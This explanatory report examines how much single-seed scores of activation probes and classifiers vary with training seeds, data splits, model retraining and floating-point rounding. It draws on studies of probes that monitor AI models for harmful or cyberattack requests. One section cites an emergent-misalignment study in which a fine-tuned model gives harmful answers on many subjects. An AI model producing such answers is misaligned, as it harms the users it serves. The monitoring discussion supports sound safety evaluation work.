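# Single-seed scores for probes and classifiers: which sources of variance an evaluation can detect

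## What is a single-seed score, and what could change it?

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict a label for the text, such as whether a prompt is a harmful request. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model holds internally. Probes are also useful for monitoring, a newer application, because the model computes its activations anyway and a probe adds very little computation. Using a second language model to process every prompt can double the computation.

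In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. A probe's test score can therefore affect whether a company deploys it and which of several candidates the company picks.

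Many papers report a single-seed score, which is a point estimate from one run, given without an interval or spread. The name comes from the seed that a run usually has, a number that starts a pseudo-random generator and so fixes every draw the program takes from that generator. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, retrained each of their probes 100 times.

### From text to score

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) built a probe for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. For one of their three data sets, they took about 100,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and labelled the harmful ones 1 and the benign ones 0. They then split the prompts 80/10/10 into a training set, from which the probe learns, a validation set, on which researchers usually settle any remaining choices, and a test set, on which the probe is scored.

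Khatri and colleagues then ran each prompt through the model and stored the 4,096 numbers that the final layer computes at the last token. They trained a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters on these vectors. Training went through the examples 50 times, adjusting the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label.

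The trained probe g turns an activation vector x into a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold τ turns that number into a label, which is harmful if g(x) > τ and harmless otherwise. The usual threshold for two classes, τ = 0.5, picks the more probable one. Kramár and colleagues instead searched for the τ with the lowest weighted error on their validation data. They weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic.

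The last step compares predicted labels with true labels on the test set. Khatri and colleagues report an F1 score (defined below) of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on Beavertails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. Their results table has one value per metric and data set. It also includes scores from earlier papers, such as those of WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 84.4% on Beavertails and 81.9% on AEGIS 2.0. The probe is 1.7 points behind WildGuard on Beavertails and 1.6 points ahead on AEGIS 2.0. Readers can't tell from single values whether either difference would hold if the same steps were repeated.

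### What the metrics count

On a test set of n examples, a probe for harmful prompts produces true positives (TP, harmful prompts that it flags), false positives (FP, harmless prompts that it flags), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). The usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / n
- true positive rate, or recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
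- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On WildJailbreak, the precision of 0.997 and the recall of 0.985 give 2 × 0.997 × 0.985 / (0.997 + 0.985) = 0.991, the F1 score above. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold τ varies over all its values. The area under it is the probability that the probe scores a randomly drawn harmful example higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half.

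Small differences in these rates can matter in practice. Among a million harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.2% produces 2,000.

Accuracy on a test set of n examples changes in steps of 1/n. A step is 0.01 percentage points on 10,000 prompts and 0.14 points on 700 prompts, about the size of the curated evaluation set that comes with Beavertails. A slight change in the activations can shift every g(x) without changing accuracy, provided that no example crosses the threshold. Accuracy also stays the same when one example goes from wrong to right and another from right to wrong. The flip rate, the share of examples whose predicted label differs between two runs, counts both of those examples. Accuracy can't differ between two runs on the same test set by more than the flip rate.

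Measuring the spread of scores takes at least two runs. For k scores s₁, …, s_k with mean m, the variance is the sum of the squared deviations (sᵢ − m)² divided by k − 1, and the standard deviation is its square root. With k = 1, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the standard deviation of a single-seed score is undefined, not zero.

### The inputs of the score

All the steps above fit into one expression:

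s = f(model, examples, split, extraction, training seed, implementation)

Each argument had one value in the run that produced s, and each could have had another.

| Input | What it covers | How it could have been different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model whose activations the probe reads | The researchers could have taken a larger model, or the same model after further training. |
| Examples | The texts and their labels | Another sample of prompts from the same source, or other annotators, would have produced another data set. |
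| Split | Which texts go into training, validation and test | A new shuffle in the same proportions would have put other prompts into the test set. |
| Extraction | The run of the model that yields the activations, with its batch size, number format, hardware and software | The same prompts in larger batches, or on another processor, can yield slightly different numbers. |
| Training seed | The random draws during the probe's training | Another seed would have started the probe from other weights. |
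| Implementation | The code and its settings: layer, token position, regularisation, threshold rule, metric | A second programmer with the same written description could have used a library with other defaults. |

Some of these inputs are random. Nobody has a reason to prefer seed 43 to seed 42, or one fair sample of prompts to another. Rounding error is also a random input. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits, and a graphics processor that adds many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time. Asking for a variance makes direct sense for a random input, because the other values were just as likely to come up.

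Other inputs, such as the layer, the code and the strength of the regularisation (a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set), are choices that a researcher usually makes for a reason. Comparing two choices gives a difference between two scores, but estimating a variance over choices requires someone to decide which alternatives count. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) treat regularisation settings as draws from a larger population and estimate how much of the total variance is due to them. The estimate holds for the range of settings included, but it is relevant to readers who will use the method with their own settings. Hagmann and colleagues object to fixing everything so that a rerun gives the same number, because they argue that this confines the conclusion to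 one training configuration on one test set.

What a seed controls varies from paper to paper. Khatri and colleagues train their network on batches of 1,024 examples with dropout, which switches off random units during training, so a seed there could set the initial weights, the order of the examples and the dropout. Kramár and colleagues use all their training examples at every step, so there is no order for a seed to set. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of probes on language models during pre-training, the standard splits all come from seed 42, while most runs set no seed for the probe's initial weights. For one experiment, the study adds three runs with seeds 43, 44 and 45, each of which sets both the split and the initial weights. The study reports this and justifies it on the grounds that its decision rule concerns the total variance of the probe's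 accuracy.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Researchers in language processing have used the word "reproducible" in incompatible ways. Some mean that the same software on the same data gives the same result, and others mean that a new team reaches the result by different means. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found no generally accepted definition and turned to metrology, the science of measurement, for a common one.

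The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) defines precision as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. It can be expressed as a standard deviation or a variance. Repeatability is precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system and place stay the same and the measurements are repeated within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when such conditions differ. According to a note, a specification should give "the conditions changed and unchanged, to the extent practical". A fourth edition of the vocabulary is in preparation (JCGM, *28th Meeting*, 2026).

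For classifiers, the conditions include code, seed, software environment and test inputs. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) lists such conditions for a program that grades essays by learners of German, Italian and Czech. The program is a text classifier that doesn't read activations, but the conditions also apply to probes. Belz collected eight scores for the program from the original paper and four later studies. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the separate grades, giving more weight to frequent grades.

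The original score was 0.726. The eight scores range from 0.680 to 0.732, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. Belz divides the standard deviation by the mean and corrects for the small sample, which gives a coefficient of variation of 3.8%. Even when the later teams kept as close to the original conditions as they could, the scores ranged from 0.680 to 0.726. Belz considers that gap large enough to pass for an impressive improvement in many language-processing papers.

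Two pairs of scores are more informative than the overall range. One team ran the original code with its original fixed seed in two software environments and got 0.680 in one and 0.722 in the other, a difference of more than four points. Another team got 0.680 with the original code and 0.732 after rewriting it in R. A fixed seed fixes only the draws from one generator, so changes elsewhere in the computation can still change the score.

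Belz counts the seed among the conditions. On that reading, testing a probe's repeatability means running the same program again with the same seed and checking whether the score is the same. Retraining with new seeds tests reproducibility, because it changes one condition.

### What an evaluation can detect

An evaluation can detect a source of variation only if it varies that source. If a team trains a probe twenty times, changing only the training seed and holding the other five inputs fixed, the twenty scores show only how f varies with the seed. A fresh extraction might move the score by five points or not at all, but the team would have recorded the same twenty scores either way, so no later statistical analysis of them can tell which is true.

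In metrology, the effect of a frozen source of variance is called systematic error. JCGM defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or changes predictably over repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. If an unusual split makes a test set easy, it raises the scores of all runs on that split alike. Running more seeds makes the average score more stable but does not remove this error.

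An evaluation can detect a source of variance only if it varies that source, and even then it may miss the effect. Two or three runs can miss a moderate effect by chance, and a metric with coarse steps can hide a small one. When two sources change together, as in the runs with seeds 43 to 45, the spread in scores includes both effects and can't be used to determine how much each source contributed.

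The rule also applies to studies that vary something other than the seed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tests each probe on activations from two numerically different runs of the same model on the same examples, and the differences it reports include an accuracy change of 0.47 percentage points. This design can detect an effect of extraction, but it holds the probe's training fixed. The paper lists retraining under several seeds as the one measurement still outstanding, because the spread between seeds would give the noise floor for judging a 0.47-point change.

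## How much does retraining the probe, or the model under it, change the score?

A probe's training seed can change its score only if the random draws affect the final weights. They have no effect on the final weights of some common probes but a substantial effect on others. The language model under the probe was also trained with a seed, but evaluations vary that seed far less often than the probe's.

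### Linear probes with a single solution

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is a standard linear probe. It has a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in the activation vector x, and an intercept b. With labels yᵢ of +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless examples, training looks for the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum is the cross-entropy. The last term is the penalty, and λ > 0 sets its strength.

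This function has exactly one minimum. Write z for yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b). The second derivative of log(1 + exp(−z)) is p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is positive for every z. The cross-entropy therefore never curves downwards, and the penalty adds an upward curvature of λ in every direction of w. The intercept has no penalty, but the cross-entropy curves upwards along b and grows without limit in both directions as long as the training set contains both classes. Two different settings of (w, b) cannot both have the lowest loss, because the loss curves upwards on the line between them and their midpoint would have a lower loss still.

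Every run that reaches the minimum ends with the same weights, regardless of its starting point or the order of its training examples, so it also gets the same score on a fixed test set.

In scikit-learn, a Python library for fitting such probes, the seed is a parameter named random_state. According to the documentation for *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, three solvers (sag, saga and liblinear) use it to shuffle the data. The default solver, lbfgs, does not use it, and neither do newton-cg and newton-cholesky. Running the default solver with twenty values of random_state on one training set therefore does the same calculation twenty times.

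A difference-of-means probe has no seed, because no step of its calculation is random once the training set is fixed. Its weight vector is the average activation of the harmful training examples minus the average activation of the harmless ones, and a common choice of threshold is halfway between the two averages.

### How a random start can survive training

The argument above concerns the exact minimum, which a solver may not reach. Solvers usually stop when the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss, is shorter than some tolerance ε. Leaving the intercept aside, the curvature of at least λ guarantees that the weights are then within ε/λ of the minimum, so two runs can differ by up to 2ε/λ. With ε = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, that is 0.02. For an activation vector of length 50, a difference of this size could move w·x by as much as 1, enough to change a predicted probability from 0.50 to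 0.73. This is the worst case, in which the difference between the two weight vectors points in exactly the direction of the activation. Still, the seed can affect the fitted weights when a loose tolerance is combined with a weak penalty.

Early stopping deliberately ends training before the minimum, typically when the validation loss stops improving. Near the minimum, each gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining distance along a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh. If ηh = 0.001, 37% of the random starting distance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) remains after 1,000 steps. Directions in which the activations hardly vary have low curvature, so the random start persists most along them.

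Without a penalty on the weights, the cross-entropy may have no minimum. With 1,000 training examples and activations of 4,096 numbers each, some hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, unless the activations happen to satisfy an exact linear relation. Each doubling of w and b then makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the cross-entropy, which approaches zero but never reaches it. The final weights therefore depend on when the program stops.

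The starting point matters in this case too. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to w is a weighted sum of the training activations, so plain gradient descent can change w only within the space those activations span, which has at most 1,000 dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 3,096, the weights keep their random initial values however long training lasts. These values have no effect on the training examples, but they do affect test scores, because new examples usually have some component in those dimensions. An L2 penalty removes them by shrinking them towards zero, and starting every run from zero weights avoids them.

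A linear probe can also have several minima if its loss has another shape. The historical example is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find a model's representation of truth without any labels. The method takes each statement in two versions, one claiming that it is true and one claiming that it is false, and computes the probe's outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two. It then minimises the average of

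(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. Reversing the signs of w and b replaces each probability by one minus itself. If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to one, this reversal changes every predicted label but leaves the loss the same. A feature other than truth can also produce a low loss if it differs consistently within the pairs, and the random start can determine which feature a run finds. The usual remedy is to train from several random starts and keep the run with the lowest loss.

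### Hidden layers, attention and graphics processors

Probes with hidden layers have many minima even with ordinary labels. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with at least one hidden layer, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Averaging the weights from before and after the swap generally gives a much worse loss, which couldn't happen if the loss were convex. These swaps don't affect the score, but the loss also has minima with different predictions, and the initial weights influence which one training finds.

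Attention probes depend on their starting values in a similar way. The version Kramár and colleagues tested passes each token's activation through an MLP to get a vector yⱼ for token j, then averages the values v·yⱼ over all tokens with weights proportional to exp(q·yⱼ). Training has to find both q and v. The random initial q gives some tokens more weight than others, so v adapts mainly to those tokens, and q then adapts to v. A different start can lead to a probe that relies on other tokens.

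Training on small batches with dropout adds two more sources of randomness. The order of the examples determines which ones are used to compute the gradient at each step, and dropout randomly disables units in the network. Because the loss has many local minima, a small difference early in training may lead to a different minimum.

Even with a fixed seed, training on a graphics processor may not be repeatable, because rounding error in the gradients can still vary from run to run. This is harmless for regularised logistic regression, which has only one minimum, so later steps shrink the difference, but in a network with many minima later steps can enlarge it. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in a network's initial weights and found that training ended at very different weights. Deep-learning libraries offer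 deterministic modes that make a run repeatable on one machine with one software version by fixing the order of operations, though they usually slow training.

### One hundred seeds per architecture

The most extensive evidence on retrained probes comes from Kramár and colleagues, who built probes for Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. They trained each architecture with 100 seeds, picked the seed with the lowest validation loss and reported that probe's test loss. This loss is the weighted error they also use to set the threshold. It gives false alarms on "hard negatives" (harmless security questions that look like attacks) even less weight than missed attacks.

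The researchers measured the effect of selection by comparing the selected probe's test loss with that of the probe whose validation loss was the median of the hundred. Selection lowered test loss by a mean of 0.008 across architectures but a median of only 0.003, which indicates that a few architectures gained a lot and most gained little. Some of the probes that take a maximum over tokens varied so much across seeds that the researchers plotted them separately.

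Architecture affected test loss more than seed selection did. At their median seeds, the best architecture had a test loss of 0.025 and the averaging linear probe had a test loss of 0.064. Kramár and colleagues report that this gap of 0.039 is over 13 times the median gain from seed selection; it is about five times the mean gain. They advise practitioners to work on architecture first, but still to sweep over several seeds.

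Differences among the leading architectures are much smaller. The top three probes trained on short prompts have test errors of 2.50%, 2.53% and 2.64%. To test whether such gaps would persist with new seeds, the researchers used a bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. They took the best of 100 probes from each of two architectures, A and B, as judged by validation loss, and estimated how often A's would have the lower test loss.

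The probe selected for further experiments takes attention-weighted averages over short windows of tokens and keeps the highest. It beat both linear baselines in every bootstrap sample and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It beat an architecture from AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, in 51% of samples, and a variant of itself that combines tokens differently in 48%. Changing only the seed could therefore reverse the order of the top three. The paper describes all three as significantly better than all baselines, but the variant's reported frequency of beating the attention probe is only "> 0.91", below the 0.95 normally expected for such a claim.

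This comparison depends mostly on three of the 100 trained probes for each architecture. When a bootstrap draws 100 runs with replacement from 100, the run with the lowest validation loss is in the draw with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and is then selected. The second-best run is selected in 23% of draws and the third-best in 8.5%, so the same three probes account for about 95% of selections. The procedure also resamples only seeds, not test prompts, so its frequencies don't include the uncertainty from a finite test set. Kramár and colleagues say that identifying a single best architecture would take more seeds or a larger evaluation set.

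### Why the best of k runs isn't a typical run

The highest score from several training runs overstates what one run usually achieves, and the excess grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of k runs exceeds the mean by the following number of standard deviations:

| Runs (k) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Standard deviation of the best score, in the same unit |
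|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 |

If accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across seeds, reporting the best of ten runs raises the score by about 1.5 points on average over reporting a single run of an equally good method. The best of 100 runs also varies, though less than a single run does (see the table's last column), so a sweep of 100 seeds gives only one draw of the best-of-100 score.

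These numbers apply in full only when a team selects and reports on the same data, where part of the gain is luck with those particular examples. Selecting on validation data and reporting on test data avoids this, and the expected gain is then the tabulated value times the correlation between validation and test scores across seeds. At a correlation of 0.3, the best of 100 runs would gain 0.75 standard deviations instead of 2.51. Kramár and colleagues found that the best seed on their test data was often much better than the one they had picked on validation data, and they suspect that a better mix of validation data would narrow the difference. They deliberately took their validation prompts from different distributions than their test prompts, which probably lowers the correlation.

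A best-of-100 score fairly describes what a team can expect if it trains 100 probes and deploys the one with the best validation loss. The median score across seeds is more informative for a reader who plans to train the probe once. Comparing one method's best-of-100 score with another method's single-run score is not a fair test of either method.

### Spread in other repeated fits

Few studies of probes report how much scores vary between runs, which readers need to know to judge whether two single-run scores differ meaningfully. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports this spread for a related kind of evaluation. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation vector into a longer vector of features, most of them zero, which researchers hope to interpret individually. SAEBench, the standard suite for evaluating sparse autoencoders, includes a test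 that trains logistic-regression probes on only k of these features.

Chanin ran each test in the suite five times with different seeds on one fixed autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. With k = 1, the probes had a mean accuracy of 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009. If two single-run scores vary independently with standard deviation s, their difference has standard deviation s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, Chanin multiplies s√2 by 2.776, the t-distribution value for four degrees of freedom, to get a threshold of about 3.93s. For these probes, two scores therefore have to differ by 0.035 before the gap is unlikely to be noise.

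A newer version of the test uses 113 data sets instead of five and sets the probes' regularisation by cross-validation. Its standard deviation is 0.001 and its threshold is 0.004. Chanin did not store activations between runs, so the spread could include the effects of recomputing them as well as those of the seed.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, retrained probes on a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. In the deterministic version they used, the initial noise fixes the final image. Their probes are image classifiers that take an intermediate, noisy state as input and predict a property of the finished image, such as whether a face is smiling. They trained each probe three times and kept the test set fixed, but changed both the training subset and the training randomness each time, so the spread in scores reflects the two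 sources together.

Three runs are enough to show that a large effect recurs. For smiling, the largest gap in mean accuracy between probes on generated trajectories and probes on ordinary images with the same amount of noise was 14.4 points. But three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to about six times the standard deviation measured from three runs.

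The seed can affect more of a fine-tuned classifier than of a probe, because fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned two models with ten seeds on each of twelve standard language tasks. They updated all of the roughly 350 million weights in RoBERTa-large, and they trained Llama3.2-3B with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, here about 2.3 million. They call their measure of spread a variance, but the formula takes a square root, so the values are standard deviations in percentage points. They also measured the percentage of examples on which two runs agree, averaged over all 45 pairs of seeds. Subtracting this from 100% gives the flip rate.

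| Task and model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, RoBERTa-large | 92.0% | 0.06 | 4.4% |
| MRPC, Llama3.2-3B | 84.0% | 0.56 | 9.7% |
| RTE from GLUE, RoBERTa-large | 85.0% | 1.48 | 8.9% |
| WiC, RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 2.77 | 19.6% |
| RTE from SuperGLUE, RoBERTa-large | 72.9% | 16.67 | 30.0% |
| COPA, RoBERTa-large | 73.0% | 16.83 | 35.1% |

On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy is almost constant across seeds, even though two runs disagree on about one example in 23. LoRA reduced the spread in accuracy on most tasks, but Bui and colleagues found no comparable improvement in agreement on individual examples.

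The standard deviations near 17 points are too large for scores scattered around a common mean. Six runs at 86% and four at 53% would give a mean of 72.8% and a standard deviation of 16.2, close to the SuperGLUE values for RTE, a task with two possible answers. If that is what happened, training failed on some seeds, and the normal distribution behind the best-of-k table would be a bad description of the scores. RTE is in both the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmark collections, but its spread is eleven times as large on SuperGLUE. The training setup probably explains much of this difference. Larger training sets were weakly associated with a smaller spread (correlation −0.39).

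Bui and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 85 language-processing papers in which 24 used a single fixed seed.

### The language model is one training run too

Retraining the language model changes every activation, so the researcher also has to fit a new probe. The spread in scores across models therefore always includes some effect of refitting the probe.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, made such comparisons possible for small models. Pythia is a family of openly available language models that all learned from the same text collection. The researchers trained nine new versions at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, which with the originals makes ten seeds per size. A seed sets the initial weights and also how the program shuffles and packs the texts into batches. The release includes 154 checkpoints from each run.

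They then trained probes on the models' activations for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, names and sentiment. The probes' F1 scores rise quickly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the models' training, then remain stable for most tasks in all but the smallest models. They conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds. Their most direct measure of change in the representations is the angle between the subspaces that two probes use. But they measure this angle between successive checkpoints of one run, so it doesn't show whether two seeds end up with similar subspaces.

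The models' answers agree less than their similar averages suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each seed's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of seed 0, using Cohen's κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, κ is about 0.5. If the four answers are equally common, pₑ is 0.25 and pₒ is about 0.625, so the two models would disagree on more than a third of the questions.

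Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model ended with accuracies more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size, and only these two runs had sudden spikes in their training loss. No run at the four smaller sizes met this criterion. Two failures in ten runs are too few to estimate a reliable rate (the 95% interval is about 3% to 56%). But a researcher who had trained only one 410-million-parameter model could have gotten one of these failures and would have had no other runs to compare it with.

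Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, separated retraining the probe from retraining the model. They trained a transformer with about 25 million parameters to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and in three simplified variants. Probes predicted from its activations whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Their main results come from one model per variant. As a check, they compared three models per variant, trained with different seeds and for less time.

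The probes' skill score, on which 1 is a perfect reading, had a standard deviation of at most 0.004 across the three models. For a linear probe on standard Othello, it was 0.003. Refitting the linear probe on a fixed model with six to ten seeds moved the score by at most 0.0007 in the cases tested, even though each seed also changed which examples were held out. So in standard Othello, retraining the model changed the score more than refitting the probe did, though both effects were tiny. The MLP probes were not refitted, and the seed would probably matter more for them.

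The same models differed far more when the researchers used the probes to intervene. They changed the activations along the linear probe's directions, as if a piece on the board had changed colour, and checked whether the model's next move fitted the new board. Their index of this fit is about −0.95 without any intervention and about +0.8 when one works well. Its standard deviation across the three models was 0.015 in standard Othello and 0.245 in a variant where players may place a piece next to any of their own. Brodjian and colleagues traced most of the variation in the second game to their selection step, which picked a different intervention strength for each seed. When they held the strength fixed, the standard deviation fell to between 0.05 and 0.07. A probe's accuracy can therefore be stable across retrained models while another result from the same probe is not, and part of the instability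 may come from tuning the method on each seed.

A third option is to retrain a component between the language model and the probe. Chanin trained four variants of one sparse autoencoder design from three seeds each and left the language model unchanged. For each of 34 metrics in the benchmark suite, Chanin split the variance in scores between the variant, the training seed and the fluctuation between checkpoints of the same run. In the older probing test with k = 1, the variant accounts for 5% of the variance and the seed for 71%. In the test with 113 data sets, the variant accounts for 27% and the seed for 8%. Only seven of the 34 metrics have a variant share above 20%, the level Chanin accepts as reliable evidence of a difference.

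Suppose a team trains each variant once and picks the one with the best score. On nine of the 34 metrics, the three seeds would have produced three different winners, which Chanin notes is no more than chance would produce. If winners were random, three seeds would produce three different winners with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³ = 0.375, or on about 13 metrics. On another nine metrics, all three seeds agree. Chance would produce this with probability 1/16, or on about two metrics, so the seeds agree more often than expected, although several of these metrics measure nearly the same thing and don't count as independent evidence. The variance shares are stronger evidence than these counts that one seed often can't separate similar autoencoders.

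Fine-tuning the model raises the same problem. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter model that gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about one. The paper's "probes" are test questions put to the model, not classifiers of activations. Across three fine-tuning seeds, 27.7% of the judged answers were misaligned (95% interval 21.3% to 34.6%).

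Nadaf calculates such intervals by resampling prompts, which doesn't show how much the rate would vary between training runs. An interval that also covers retraining needs a second variance term. For m prompts and k training runs, the variance of the average rate is roughly

σ²_prompt/m + σ²_seed/k

Adding prompts reduces only the variance from sampling prompts. With a single training run, the variance between runs stays at its full size and can't be estimated. Nadaf states a related limit for a control experiment that removes a random subspace from the model's activations. The control uses a single random draw, so its interval covers variation between prompts but not between draws.

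### When the model's seed matters

Whether to count the variance from retraining the model depends on what the score is meant to describe. A company that monitors one released model needs to know how well the probe works on that model's activations. It can ignore the spread across models that other seeds would have produced, because its users will never use those models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, retraining the probe 100 times on the one existing model was therefore the appropriate experiment. When the company updates the model, the activations change, and the old test score no longer describes the monitor in use.

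A claim about a kind of model, for example that language models of a certain size represent sentiment linearly, also covers the models that other seeds would have produced. For such a claim, testing one model gives a sample of one, however many probe seeds or test prompts are used. Because training runs are expensive, public collections of models trained with several seeds mostly contain small models. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another team trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with different seeds but hasn't released the intermediate checkpoints. Researchers who can't retrain a large model can still limit their claim to the model they tested, as Nadaf does by stating in the abstract that all measurements come from one model.

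## Do repeated extractions give the same activations?

Two extractions from the same text can give slightly different activations, even though extraction involves no random draws. The computer rounds every intermediate result, and the rounding depends on how the software arranges the calculation. These differences rarely change a probe's prediction about a prompt. They matter more when the probe is applied to text the model has just generated, because a rounding difference can change which text the model generates.

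### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating point, as a sign, a fraction and an exponent that sets the scale. The fraction bits limit the precision, and the exponent bits limit the range. Language models commonly run in one of three formats:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
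| float16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |

Floating-point addition isn't associative, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078, so results between 1 and about 1.0039 round to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. In float32, both orders give the same result.

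Activations are the result of a long series of such sums. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one entry of a matrix product can be the sum of 4,096 terms, and the software can add them in many orders.

### How the batch size changes the order

A graphics processor carries out each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, with a small program called a kernel, which divides the work among many cores. Some kernels used in training add the cores' partial sums as the cores finish, in an unpredictable order. A language model's forward pass, the calculation that produces the activations, normally uses no such kernels. When the AI company Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) disputes the common explanation,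 which it quotes from Yuan and colleagues, that results vary because of this unpredictable order.

The order in which a kernel adds numbers depends on the shape of the batch. With many rows, each core can compute the full sums for its own rows. With few rows, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial results. A sum of 100 numbers might become five sums of 20. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose terms were as large as a million.

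A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives each row the same result, bit for bit, no matter how many other rows are in the batch. Standard kernels don't guarantee this for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three transformer operations that involve long sums. In attention, the order in which terms are added can also depend on how the software splits a long text for processing.

PyTorch, a widely used library for running neural networks, doesn't guarantee batch invariance. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), the first element of a batched matrix product need not match the product of the first elements bit for bit. PyTorch's deterministic mode doesn't guarantee batch invariance either. According to the documentation for *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, it guarantees the same output only for the same input. A kernel's input is the whole batch, so the guarantee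 doesn't cover a text that is run once in a batch of 4 and again in a batch of 16.

A researcher who reruns an extraction script on the same machine with the same batches will therefore usually get identical activations, but this doesn't test whether a different batch size would change them. In a deployed service, the batch size changes constantly because the software groups whatever requests arrive together, and no user controls the other users' traffic.

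Batch-invariant kernels avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size, but they are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short responses from Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with default kernels and 42 seconds with its improved batch-invariant version. SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the kernels the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same result on another type of processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes kernels that do, by restricting all arithmetic to one standardised operation.

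### From rounding to different text

In greedy decoding (temperature zero), a model generates text by always choosing the most probable next token, so it should produce the same text every time. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is more probable. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once two runs choose different tokens, they continue from different texts.

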